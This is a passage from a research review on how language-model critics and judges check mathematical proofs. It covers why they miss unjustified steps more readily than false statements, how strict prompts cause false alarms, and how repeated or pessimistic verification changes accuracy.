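Since $t$ lies between 0 and 1, this is at most 5. This calculation is almost all of the proof, and o4-mini's solution omits it entirely.

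o4-mini could recognise this kind of gap when asked to criticise its own work. On a problem in two variables with $a+b=1$, it had claimed that symmetry forces any extreme value to occur at $a=\tfrac12$. In its critique, it noted that symmetry makes the derivative zero there but doesn't rule out zeros elsewhere. It filled the gap in its revised solution by proving that the function is convex. In a test on 40 problems, one round of self-criticism raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 43% to 48%, or about two more problems.

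### A derivation with a missing rule

People can disagree about what is obvious in an inequality proof. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard with 900 puzzles, each a list of facts and rules in plain English with a conclusion to derive. At each step, solvers must cite the facts, rules and earlier steps they use. A language model translates the step into logical notation, and Prover9, an automated theorem prover, tests whether the cited premises are enough to prove the step's conclusion.

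In one puzzle, Rule 5 reads, in shortened form, "Operational and Dispensers together imply Controlled". The model QwQ-32B reasoned as follows:

1. Step 1 establishes Operational.
2. Fact 2 in the puzzle gives Dispensers.
3. Step 2 concludes Controlled, citing only Step 1 and Fact 2.

The cited premises don't connect Operational and Dispensers to Controlled. Both could be true while Controlled is false, so the formal checker rejected the step. Adding Rule 5 to the premises would have ruled out that combination, but QwQ-32B didn't cite it. Every evaluator accepted a solution by Qwen3-235B that did cite the rule, but the language-model judges also accepted QwQ-32B's version without it. Wu and colleagues call this a gap-filling bias, meaning that a judge may supply the missing rule itself and then credit the solver with it.

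The example shows only that judges failed to enforce a citation rule. In an ordinary proof, leaving out Rule 5 would be acceptable, because a reader can find it in the puzzle's list in seconds. The omission counts as an error here because the task requires citations. The example doesn't show that judges would accept a conclusion when the missing rule appears nowhere in the problem and needs its own proof.

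Wu and colleagues also describe a judge rejecting a valid step. A solver knew that at least one of two statements was true and that each of them implied "not infected", and drew the conclusion in one step. Prover9 confirmed the step, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, judging it directly, called it invalid. (The example's caption, apparently in error, describes the judge as accepting the step.) So a judge that overlooks a missing rule can also reject a valid step because it is compressed.

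The paper doesn't measure how often judges fill gaps over the whole dataset. It does report how often each evaluator agreed with people:

| Evaluator | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole derivations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.25% | 71.46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, thinking mode | 87.19% | 83.59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.11% | 83.91% |
| Prover9, with Gemini 2.5 Flash translating | 97.57% | 94.85% |
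| Prover9, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translating | 98.80% | 95.22% |

The three judges had reference solutions, which the Prover9 systems lacked. The judges disagreed with the human annotators on 13% to 23% of steps. These disagreements include wrongly rejected steps and every other kind of error, so they set only an upper limit on gap-filling in this sample. The annotators were graduate students among the paper's authors, and they judged logical validity, as Prover9 does. Annotators who allowed for what a reader can supply might have agreed with the judges more often.

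### Which numbers can stand side by side

The three studies mean different things by a gap:

| Study | What gets a label | What counts as a gap | What a solver may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | Each step | A conclusion that earlier correct steps don't support, with no label of its own | An argument similar to an earlier one, if the annotator confirms that it carries over |
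| Sheng and colleagues, gap judge | The whole solution | A non-obvious claim or skipped step without justification, apart from conclusions drawn from special cases | Simple algebra and well-known theorems |
| Wu and colleagues | Each step and the whole derivation | A conclusion that the cited premises don't entail | No premise, though several inferences may share one step |

Within each study, the critics judged the same material under the same rules, so their scores are comparable. The drop from ProcessBench to Hard2Verify is also meaningful, because both use the same task and formula. Comparisons between the three studies are much less safe. GPT-5 rejected 94% of flawed solutions in Hard2Verify, and Sheng and colleagues' gap judge caught at least 95% of solutions with gaps. But GPT-5 had to catch any error in a full olympiad solution, while the gap judge looked for only one kind of fault,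 and a solution that passes it may still contain false statements.

The agreement rates in Wu and colleagues' table are plain accuracies, so they can't be read as TNRs.

The critic gpt-oss-120b rejected 80% of flawed solutions in Hard2Verify, where it labelled every step, and 39% of invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' test, where it gave one verdict on the whole proof. It also accepted fewer sound solutions in Hard2Verify, 88% against 95%. Step-by-step labelling may explain part of the difference, but the proofs differed as well. Kong and colleagues had removed those that were trivial to judge, while more than a third of the solutions in Hard2Verify came from Claude Sonnet 4, whose errors were the easiest for critics to catch. Separating these explanations would require the same critic to judge the same proofs both ways.

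## Why is a missing argument harder to catch than a false statement?

Neither Kong and colleagues' counts of missed flaws nor Yang and colleagues' detection rates show that missing arguments are harder to catch than false statements. A better test is to damage the same texts in two ways, by deletion and by insertion. Three studies from 2026 come close, but none used proofs.

### Deletions and insertions in the same texts

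In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) asked judges whether the answer followed from worked solutions to grade-school word problems. One version of each solution lacked a required step, and another contained a plausible but invented supporting fact. The table gives the share of solutions to 150 problems that each judge marked invalid.

| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
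|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The three smaller judges approved most solutions with a deleted step and most with invented support. The largest judge caught far more inventions than deletions, and it rejected solutions with a deleted step hardly more often than intact ones. Madiraju had predicted the opposite, that judges would accept invented support more readily than gaps.

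This is weak evidence about proofs, because the deleted steps were often easy to restore. Suppose someone has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 3 pencils. If someone deletes the line $12\times 8=96$ from the solution, the last line $96-3=93$ still follows and any reader can restore the missing step, so a judge is right to accept the solution. Madiraju concedes this point. The experiment also had no solutions with plain arithmetic errors for comparison, and no judge was told to check that every step was present.

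*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on clinical notes that AI systems draft from a doctor's conversation with a patient. Each clean note was paired with a damaged version that either lacked a fact from the conversation (293 pairs) or contained an added or altered one (202 pairs). The study measured how often a judge scored the damaged note below the clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Four of the designs only had to check that the conversation supported the note's contents, so they had little reason to notice an omission. But the four that also had to check for completeness did little better on omissions, at 0.54 to 0.63.

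In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models reviewed answer keys, which should list every acceptable answer to a question. The models detected a planted extra answer six to seven times as often as a planted omission. Part of that gap came from reviewers that also flagged keys with no planted error. After subtracting those false alarms, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for extra answers and 9 for omissions, and the uncertainty range for omissions includes zero.

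There is good evidence that omissions are harder to catch than false statements in notes and answer keys, and the same may well be true of proofs, though it is hard to guess how large the difference is there. It could be larger than in notes, because a conversation records what a note should contain, but a critic has no list of the arguments a proof needs. It could also be smaller, because a shortened note can still read smoothly, while a leap in a proof leaves a conclusion that doesn't follow from the lines above it, which an attentive reader can see.

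### A true claim survives every test

Critics can refute a false claim with one counterexample. If a solver writes "since $abc=1$, each of the numbers is at least 1", the numbers 2, 1 and 1/2 show that this is false. No counterexample exists for "the minimum is at $a=b=c$", because the claim is true, and recomputing the sum there gives 3, as the solver said. Testing can even do harm, since each test the claim passes gives the critic more reason to believe it without improving the solver's argument.

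The critic can still refute the inference, but it must state the general rule behind the step and then find another problem where that rule fails, such as minimising $xy$ with $x+y=2$. If the solver had written only "clearly $a+b+c\ge 3$", there would be no rule to refute, and the critic could only object that the claim needs a proof.

Naik and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b as a critic with two prompts. One told it to look for a simple counterexample to every lemma stated in the proof. The other told it to pretend not to know much mathematics and to demand justification for every non-trivial claim. The critic reached different verdicts under the two prompts on 51% of the problems. The second prompt is probably harsher in general, so this figure doesn't measure how many gaps a search for counterexamples misses. But it suggests that searching for false statements is a poor substitute for checking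 that each step is justified.

A false statement is easier to catch than a missing argument only if the critic checks it. In another of Madiraju's experiments, Gemma-4-E2B continued a chain of reasoning in which one intermediate value was either missing or wrong. The wrong value could be checked against the problem, but the model flagged it only 34% of the time. When the affected value came late in the chain, the model still reached the right answer in 97.9% of cases with the value missing, but in only 34.5% with the value wrong. The model was solving problems rather than judging solutions, but critics could well fail to check values in the same way.

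A true claim logically cannot have a counterexample. It is unknown how many of the critics' missed flaws this explains, because no study here reports separate miss rates for false claims and for true but unsupported ones.

### The critic supplies the argument itself

Naik and colleagues read the analyses critics wrote when they accepted flawed proofs, and illustrated two kinds of failure. Both examples come from gpt-oss-120b judging olympiad proofs with a general prompt that asks whether a solution is logically sound and reaches the right answer.

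One proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and the critic repeated the combination in its own analysis and approved the proof. The other proof had an incomplete case analysis. The critic invented the missing justification, which was central to the proof, and passed the proof without reporting a gap.

Only the invented justification involves a missing argument. A critic that repeats an invalid combination has missed a bad inference that was on the page, which counts against the idea that critics handle visible errors well. Using the same model as prover and critic may make that failure more common. *QED* reports that a critic built on the prover's model shared its reasoning tendencies and often missed subtle flaws, even in a separate call that couldn't see the prover's thinking. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports a similar pattern for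 ProofGrader, a grader built on OpenAI's o3. It made errors on 28.9% of o3's solutions, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% for other models' solutions.

The symmetry proof shows how a critic can supply the missing argument itself. Once a strong critic has confirmed the claim with AM-GM, it has a valid proof, and it will mark the step correct unless it compares that proof with the solver's sentence.

Madiraju found a related pattern in models that answer questions. One problem asked for a total in dollars but gave no prices. When the question included the invented, irrelevant remark that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't determine the total without financial information. When the invented remark was instead that Jones sold each item for \$3, the model computed $14\times 3=42$ and answered \$42. Across four models, responses flagged the question as unanswerable 8 to 30 points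 less often when the invented remark contained a usable number. Madiraju notes that accepting a premise the questioner states is often reasonable. Still, this suggests that models check more when they are stuck than when they can proceed. An unproved lemma lets a critic proceed, because the next step can use it.

Kong and colleagues found that better provers rejected more invalid proofs. This is awkward for the explanation that critics accept gaps because they can fill them, since better provers should then accept more incomplete proofs. However, the study's figures combine gaps with every other kind of flaw, and a strong prover could catch many more false statements while still accepting the gaps it finds easy. Comparing a critic's miss rate on gaps it can fill with its miss rate on gaps it can't would test the explanation.

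Critics therefore sometimes supply the missing argument. Naik and colleagues call both failures prevalent across all the models they tested, but give no counts. They also found prompts that led the same critic to catch both example errors, so it was able to detect them. Wu and colleagues' judges accepted a derivation that never cited a rule it needed, which may be another case.

### Nothing on the page to point at

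A false statement is on the page for a critic to check, but to find a missing argument, the critic has to work out what should have been there, which can be as hard as writing that part of the proof. Chen and colleagues make this point about answer keys. A reviewer can check whether each listed answer belongs, but finding a missing one means redoing the work of the person who wrote the key.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested, without mathematics, whether language models find missing text harder to detect than added text. They gave models a complete poem and a copy with about a tenth of the lines missing, and asked for the missing lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1-mini had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2. When the researchers instead inserted foreign lines into the poems, all three models scored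 close to 99.5. Letting models reason at length before answering raised scores for finding omissions by only 7.9% on average.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble noticing missing text because of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. Attention matches a query against the "keys" of words that are present, and a deleted line has no key. They found that inserting a placeholder wherever a line was missing improved performance by 35.7% on average. That fits the hypothesis, but a placeholder would help any reader, because it shows where every gap is. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

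This explanation fits one kind of unjustified step much better than the other. The symmetry claim is on the page, so a critic can ask why it holds. A forgotten case or an unstated assumption leaves no sentence to question. In the plane-dual problem from *QEDBench*, where the graph has to be connected, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a flawed proof 0.9 out of 1, a passing score. It praised the proof's structure and never mentioned the missing assumption.

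Omissions are even harder to catch when the text mentions the missing thing elsewhere. In Fox and colleagues' best design, the judge scored 0.690 when a fact had been removed from a note entirely, but 0.526 when a restatement of it remained under another heading. Similarly, a critic might be more likely to miss that a lemma is never proved if the proof announces it in the outline and uses it twice.

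The best evidence that finding the flaw is a large part of the difficulty comes from Nie and colleagues, who had gpt-oss-120b judge solutions to research problems and measured how well it ranked bad items above good ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). It scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 when it was given a specific proposed error and had to decide whether that error invalidated the solution. The comparison covers all kinds of error, not just missing arguments, and the second score may be higher partly because imaginary errors are easy to dismiss.

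Omissions aren't equally hard for every reader to catch. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. If that holds more widely, the difference in difficulty comes more from how models read than from omissions themselves. Fox and colleagues also gave their model judges no reasoning budget. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, letting GPT-5.1 reason first almost eliminated the gap between judging single answers and listing all of them, but only for sets defined by a compact rule, and the arguments a proof needs don't form such a set.

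For notes, poems and answer keys, then, the evidence is direct. For proofs, we have individual cases and a strong analogy.

### Labels that depend on the reader

Whether an argument is detailed enough depends on the reader, unlike whether a sum is correct. Some of a critic's apparent failures to catch gaps may therefore be disagreements among the people who wrote the labels. If experts disagree more often about gaps than about false statements, a critic that is equally good at both will look worse on gaps.

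Experts disagree about marks even when the flaws were planted deliberately. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* introduced flaws into reference solutions to the 2025 USAMO so that each would lose particular marks. Two experts then graded the 48 resulting solutions out of 7. They gave the same mark in 58% of cases and were within one point of each other in 85%. When only a 7 counts as valid, a one-point difference can change a proof's label.

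Fox and colleagues saw something similar when they had models grade how much each omitted fact mattered. Two models agreed barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.66 with a written rubric, though using a different pair of models and more items also contributed.

Unstated conventions cause trouble even for careful checkers. The step-level system in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* accepted 8 of 11 valid research proofs. It failed to accept the other three because of ambiguous conventions in their fields, which a specialist would probably have known.

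Noisy labels can't be the main cause of the asymmetry in notes, though. Fox and colleagues deleted facts from the notes and checked that they were gone, so the labels didn't depend on anyone's judgment of what was missing, but the judges still did badly. Noise also doesn't explain why most critics lean towards acceptance, since random disagreement should produce false alarms as well as missed flaws. It probably makes critics look worse at finding gaps than they are, but nobody has measured by how much.

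### What training rewards

Researchers often train models by rewarding right final answers or, for critics, right verdicts. A model can earn either reward without finding where an argument lacks support. On Sheng and colleagues' inequality problems, most solutions with right answers had a logical gap. A critic trained on those problems to predict whether the answer is right would be rewarded for accepting all of these flawed solutions. A critic rewarded for its verdicts on expert-labelled proofs learns from better labels, but it gets the same reward whether it rejects an incomplete proof because of the gap or for an invented reason.

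The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) followed two small open models through their training. Three other models rated each answer with and without its explanation. Without explanations, the raters accepted some of Tulu 3.1 8B's wrong answers to grade-school problems. Reading the explanations led them to reject 71.7% of these before preference optimisation, which trains a model towards responses that people or other models prefer, but only 60.2% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues think that this training made explanations of wrong answers more fluent and so removed cues that would have exposed them.

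That would make a critic's work harder, but it is about how provers write. It is also about wrong answers, and many unjustified steps lead to right ones.

Training a critic on a more specific signal sometimes helps. Nie and colleagues rewarded a critic for deciding whether a proposed error was substantial, then measured the share of invalid solutions it rejected while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones. That share rose from 70.4% to 89.6% on Putnam problems and from 58.0% to 62.3% on research problems, but fell from 84.7% to 83.2% on Pandit and colleagues' olympiad solutions. The Putnam gain suggests that ordinary training doesn't fully teach critics to weigh errors. But the results don't separate missing arguments from other errors, and no study here compares two copies of a critic trained on the same proofs, one to give verdicts and the other to locate gaps, so the training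 explanation remains only plausible.

### Failing to notice and failing to weigh

All of this assumes that critics overlook gaps, but Huang and Yang report nearly the opposite. They observed that their verifier seldom missed critical errors, and that running it a few more times would very likely catch one it had missed. They complained instead about the trivial gaps it flagged. They give no numbers and don't mention how often it missed a real gap, so it may still have missed some. But their experience suggests that a critic may also have a different weakness, noticing every missing detail without being able to tell which ones matter.

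To separate these weaknesses, we need flag rates on three versions of the same proof. Overlooking gaps and misjudging them would produce different patterns:

| Critic | Complete proof | Routine detail deleted | Necessary argument deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks gaps | Rarely flags | Rarely flags | Rarely flags |
| Notices gaps but can't weigh them | Rarely flags | Often flags | Often flags |
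| Notices and weighs them | Rarely flags | Rarely flags | Often flags |

TPR and TNR alone can't show why a critic accepts an argument with gaps. A low TNR could mean that the critic failed to detect the gaps or that it detected them and accepted the argument anyway.

The evidence is mixed on whether critics overlook gaps or can't judge their importance, and the answer seems to depend on the instructions. Madiraju's largest judge, which only had to decide whether the answer followed, behaved like a critic that overlooks gaps. Huang and Yang's verifier, told to report every issue, behaved more like one that can't tell which issues matter. Fox and colleagues varied the instructions directly. A judge giving a yes-or-no verdict flagged 9.6% of notes with omissions and 8.9% of clean notes when it only had to check that the contents had support. When it also had to check for completeness, it flagged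 40.3% and 31.8%. The extra instruction raised the flagging rate for both kinds of notes but made the judge only slightly better at telling them apart.

Proof critics often err in both directions, as GPT-5.5 did in Kong and colleagues' test. The three baseline critics in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* confidently approved some invalid proofs in all three trials and rejected valid ones for pedantic reasons. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov and colleagues' completeness verifier accepted omitted steps and wrongly rejected three solutions, one of them for not stating an analogy explicitly enough.

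Sometimes a critic sees the problem and gives it too little weight. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* examines 50 solutions on which ProofGrader's marks were far from the experts'. When a proof relied on a false universal claim, ProofGrader often described the fault as "missing justification" and gave partial credit, although the false claim invalidated the whole method. So a critic that is lenient towards gaps can also be lenient towards false statements that it mistakes for gaps. ProofGrader wasn't lenient overall, since it marked 12.2% of solutions more than a point too low and 10.8% more than a point too high.

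*QEDBench* claims that judges readily identify a fatal flaw but still award generous credit. Its plane-dual example doesn't support that, because the judge never mentioned the missing assumption.

Critics told to look for gaps seem to notice many of them but misjudge their importance, while critics asked only for a verdict seem to miss more. The rise from 0.68 to 0.90 in Nie and colleagues' test suggests, however, that gpt-oss-120b judges the importance of errors fairly well once someone points them out. But their test doesn't compare necessary arguments with routine details, which is the comparison that matters here.

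### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have deleted the justification for a step in one copy of a proof and put a false statement at the same point in another, and then shown both to the same critics. Here is how the copies could look for the running example, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive and $abc=1$:

| Version | Text of the proof |
|---|---|
| Complete | By AM-GM, $\frac{a+b+c}{3}\ge\sqrt[3]{abc}=1$, so $a+b+c\ge 3$. |
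| Routine detail deleted | By AM-GM, $a+b+c\ge 3$. |
| Justification deleted | Clearly $a+b+c\ge 3$. |
| Bad reason, true claim | By symmetry the minimum is at $a=b=c$, where the sum is 3. |
| False statement | Since $abc=1$, each number is at least 1, so $a+b+c\ge 3$. |

The false version is a fair match for the others because it reaches the same conclusion, its last inference is valid, and only the claim about each number is wrong. Real test proofs would have to be longer, with the flaw at a step that the rest of the proof depends on. Experts would confirm that the deleted argument isn't routine for the intended reader. The researchers would drop any proof the experts disagreed on, which would remove most of the label noise. A critic should get credit only for naming the right step.

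Comparing the last three rows would show whether true but unsupported claims are harder to catch than false ones, and whether a bad reason hides the gap better than no reason. The two deletions would show whether the critic can tell a necessary argument from a detail. To test the other explanations, researchers could ask the critic, in a separate session, to prove each deleted claim. If the critic misses gaps because it fills them in itself, it should miss more of the gaps it can fill. Researchers could also write "proof omitted" in place of the deleted argument. If the critic then flags many more gaps, it had been failing to notice them.

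The experiment needn't be large. Suppose a critic judges 200 pairs, each with one incomplete and one false copy. In 40 pairs it misses only the gap, in 20 it misses only the falsehood, and in the rest it catches both or misses both. Its miss rate is then 10 percentage points higher for gaps than for falsehoods, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

Some of the material already exists. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* pairs damaged USAMO solutions with their intact originals and gives the type and severity of each flaw. The 48 hand-made damaged solutions cover only six problems, but the researchers have a pipeline for producing more. Naik and colleagues have 140 flawed olympiad proofs, each with a description of its error. Sorting those errors into gaps and falsehoods would give the first miss rates for each type, but the two types would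 appear in different proofs, so a difference in miss rates could still come from the proofs themselves.

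## Can a critic be stricter without rejecting sound proofs?

A critic that rejects every proof has a TNR of 100%, so catching more gaps helps only if the critic still accepts sound proofs. In the running example, a good critic should reject "clearly $a+b+c\ge 3$" and accept "by AM-GM, $a+b+c\ge 3$", which omits only the fact that the cube root of $abc$ is 1. Some of the strongest critics often reject proofs for similarly harmless omissions.

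### Complaints about routine detail

In the test by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 95 valid proofs. The researchers attributed 94 of these rejections to over-strictness, meaning that the model objected to a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation. The test counted a proof with even a recoverable slip as invalid, so GPT-5.5 wasn't just exaggerating small errors.

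Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much more lenient critic, rejected 17 valid proofs, 12 of them because it was too strict. In the other five, its interpretation of a definition or convention differed from the one used in the proof. In Kong and colleagues' example of such a mismatch, a critic rejected a proof for building the Borel sets, a standard family of sets of real numbers, from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both give the same family.

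The answer format may explain some of GPT-5.5's rejections. Critics had to write an assessment and a list of errors, and the scoring model inferred the verdict mainly from the list. Critics also had instructions to note any under-justified step and "judge conservatively". A critic that listed a routine omission only for completeness could therefore count as rejecting the proof.

Letting a critic accept obvious claims is not enough to stop it from rejecting sound proofs. Guo and colleagues let their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accept such claims, but it still objected to unfamiliar theorems. A proof failed if the judge marked any of ten error types, so one doubtful mark for "incomplete proof" was enough to fail it.

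Strictness also varies between models that follow the same prompt. Guo and colleagues had two other models judge the ten provers on the same problems. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 29% of the proofs, DeepSeek-R1 42% and Doubao-1.6, a ByteDance model, 51%. On 240 proofs, Gemini's verdicts correlated at 0.88 with human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two more lenient judges were therefore probably further from the human standard than Gemini, even though Guo and colleagues called Gemini too strict.

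Huang and Yang's olympiad critic also flagged trivial gaps. They report that the errors it called critical were not always critical, but the passages almost always needed some revision. A complaint can therefore be useful to the writer even when it is a bad reason to reject the proof.

### What a stricter prompt changes

To measure the effect of the prompt alone, Naik and colleagues gave six models the same olympiad proofs under three prompts: one with minimal grading instructions, one with a marking rubric, and one that demanded a strict step-by-step check. The strict prompt caused the largest drops in balanced accuracy, including 27.3 points for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

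Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR, so that drop means their sum fell by 54.6 points. If the strict prompt didn't lower GPT-5.2's TNR, its TPR must have fallen by at least 54.6 points, which means it rejected more than half of the sound proofs.

Most of the models accepted almost no flawed proofs under the strict prompt. Naik and colleagues point out that the models may not have found the flaws, since a critic that rejects most proofs will also reject most flawed ones. They suggest that checking step by step may make a critic overlook the wider structure of a proof, which can resolve what looks like a problem in a single step.

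The strict standard may matter more than the step-by-step format. Pandit and colleagues' critics also judged every step, but under a lenient definition of a correct step, and the format reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's false alarms. Nobody has yet compared a lenient and a strict standard using the same format and proofs, so this explanation is tentative.

Naik and colleagues also used a coding agent to search for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120b find errors. These prompts produced false alarms on up to 37.3% of sound proofs. One of the strictest told the critic to assume that the proof was wrong and to reject it if it doubted any step. Even with that prompt, the critic failed to identify the right error in 32 of 140 flawed proofs (23%).

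A demanding prompt makes a critic reject proofs on less doubt, but it doesn't ensure that the critic doubts the right step. A critic told to distrust everything may reject the symmetry proof because the solver didn't show that $1+1+1=3$. That counts as a correct rejection, but the same habit will lead it to reject the sound AM-GM proof. To improve both TPR and TNR, the critic has to get better at telling such proofs apart. Naik and colleagues tried to do this by combining specialised prompts.

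### Training a critic on sound proofs

The mix of proofs in a critic's training data can also make it too strict. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B as a critic in stages and tested each version on the same 94 proofs, which they had kept out of training:

| Training data | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Initial expert-labelled proofs | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert-labelled proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% |
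| About 1,200 sound proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |

With the extra flawed proofs, the critic caught more errors but also rejected more sound proofs. Adding sound proofs raised the share of sound proofs it accepted (TPR) by 24.6 points and lowered the share of flawed proofs it caught (TNR) by only 2.8. This is the clearest evidence here that a critic can reject fewer sound proofs and still catch almost as many flawed ones.

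To obtain the sound proofs, Kong and colleagues had the original provers repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions. Strong models, including GPT-5.5, then checked the repairs. Because GPT-5.5 tends to reject proofs that omit steps by convention, the proofs that passed may have been unusually detailed. The trained critic could still be too harsh on the terse proofs that specialists write for each other.

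### Requiring every run to accept

Another approach is *pessimistic verification*, in which the critic runs several times and a proof passes only if every run accepts it. MathArena's rule of keeping the lowest of three marks follows the same logic. Huang and Yang accept a solution only after it passes five runs.

Suppose one run of a critic misses a particular fatal gap half the time and raises a false alarm on a sound proof 5% of the time. If the runs were independent, $n$ runs would all miss the gap with probability $0.5^n$, and at least one would raise a false alarm on the sound proof with probability $1-0.95^n$.

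| Runs | Chance that all miss the gap | Chance of a false alarm on a sound proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14% |
| 5 | 3% | 23% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 34% |

Eight runs would nearly eliminate the missed gap, at the cost of rejecting a third of the sound proofs.

Majority voting amplifies whatever the critic usually does. If each run catches a subtle gap 30% of the time, a majority of nine independent runs will catch it only 10% of the time, which is worse than a single run. At least one of the nine will catch it 96% of the time. On olympiad proofs, *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* found that majority voting made almost no difference as the number of runs grew, while pessimistic verification, which rejects a proof if any run objects, kept improving balanced F1.

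Checking each whole proof twelve times with GPT-5-mini raised its balanced F1 from 0.78 to 0.87 but cost twelve times as much as checking once. The researchers therefore also tested a progressive version, in which the critic first reads the whole proof. If it finds no error, it checks each half separately, and then each quarter, always with the full proof available for context. The process stops as soon as a check finds an error, so obviously bad proofs need few checks. With at most seven checks per proof, this version reached a balanced F1 of 0.85 at 2.4 times the cost of a single run.

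On 1,000 olympiad proofs, the progressive version made GPT-5-mini better at catching flawed proofs but worse at accepting sound ones. The share of flawed proofs it rejected (TNR) rose from about 66% (inferred from the published F1 score) to 81.6%, while the share of sound proofs it accepted (TPR) fell from 91.7% to 85.0%.

The prompt probably helped to limit that loss by having the critic accept a solution whose only problems were minor and easily fixable, such as a notational typo or a small slip that the solver later corrected. Each check could therefore be fairly tolerant even though the rule for combining the checks was strict. If the critic could reject a solution over any doubt, each additional run would add another chance of rejecting a sound proof for a routine omission.

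### Errors that every run repeats

Repeated runs of a critic can't be assumed to be independent, because they share a model, a prompt and a proof. Kong and colleagues showed how much this matters by running their final critic eight times on each of the 94 held-out proofs and accepting a proof only if all eight runs did. Their single-run figures are most likely averages over four separate runs, which is how they report scores unless they state otherwise.

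| | One run | Eight runs, if independent | Eight runs, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proofs accepted (TPR) | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |
| Flawed proofs rejected (TNR) | 77.0% | over 99.99% | 85.0% |

If the eight runs were independent, the critic would have accepted only $0.814^8$, or about 19%, of the sound proofs. Instead, it accepted almost as many as it did with a single run. It would also have rejected nearly all the flawed proofs, but 15% of them passed all eight runs.

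Both results make sense if the critic's verdict depends mostly on the proof and only slightly on chance. For example, if the critic always rejects the same five of 100 sound proofs and never rejects the others, its false-alarm rate is 5% whether it runs once or eight times.

The critic rejected 20.6% of the sound proofs at least once in eight runs, and a typical single run rejected 18.6%. So it rejected those proofs in about nine runs out of ten on average ($18.6/20.6$). The ratio for flawed proofs is nearly the same, $77/85$. When this critic rejects a proof, rightly or wrongly, it almost always rejects it again in other runs.

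Repetition mostly fixes occasional lapses. A single run missed 23% of the flawed proofs, and about two-thirds of those misses came from proofs that every run accepted. Even a hundred runs would probably catch few of these. For the same reason, eight runs added few false alarms, but they couldn't remove the ones the critic already raised consistently.

The sample is small, and the published eight-run rates are consistent with 34 sound and 60 flawed proofs. With that split, the fall in TPR is less than one proof and the rise in TNR is about five. Chance could explain much of the improvement, but not how far the results are from the independent prediction. This critic also had a reference solution, which may have made its verdicts more consistent than an ordinary critic's.

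Naik and colleagues found a similar pattern with other models. They ran the best single prompt twelve times and chose the voting threshold that worked best in hindsight, but this still did worse than a set of different prompts. They attribute this to highly correlated votes. The share of proofs on which all runs agreed also fell only slowly as the number of runs rose from one to seven.

Repetition should therefore help more when a critic's verdicts vary more. Smaller models are less consistent, and in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* they tended to gain more from repeated checking. Twelve runs raised the balanced F1 of Qwen3-30B, a small open model, from 0.52 to 0.77. Weaker models also lost more TPR, which is expected if more of their false alarms are random.

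### Some false alarms are real errors

A rejection counts as a false alarm when the proof is labelled correct, but the label can be wrong. The same researchers read some of the cases in which a critic using progressive verification had rejected a proof labelled correct, and classified each objection as critical, minor or nonsense. Critical objections identified serious errors that the original graders had overlooked, including skipped steps that are difficult to fill in.

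| Critic | Critical | Minor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

In 27 of 50 apparent false alarms from the three stronger critics, the critic had pointed to a critical error. If these cases are typical, roughly half of the measured loss in TPR for such critics isn't real. The reviewers were evaluating their own method and knew what the critic had objected to, so they may have been inclined to agree with it. But their results are consistent with the mislabelled solutions that Nie and colleagues found in Pandit and colleagues' benchmark.

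By contrast, Kong and colleagues classed 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false alarms as over-strict. One reason may be that their experts had model-written assessments and error analyses beside each proof, with instructions not to trust them by default. The experts could therefore often consider a model's objections before calling a proof valid. They should then have overlooked fewer errors, so a larger share of the false alarms should be complaints that an expert would dismiss.

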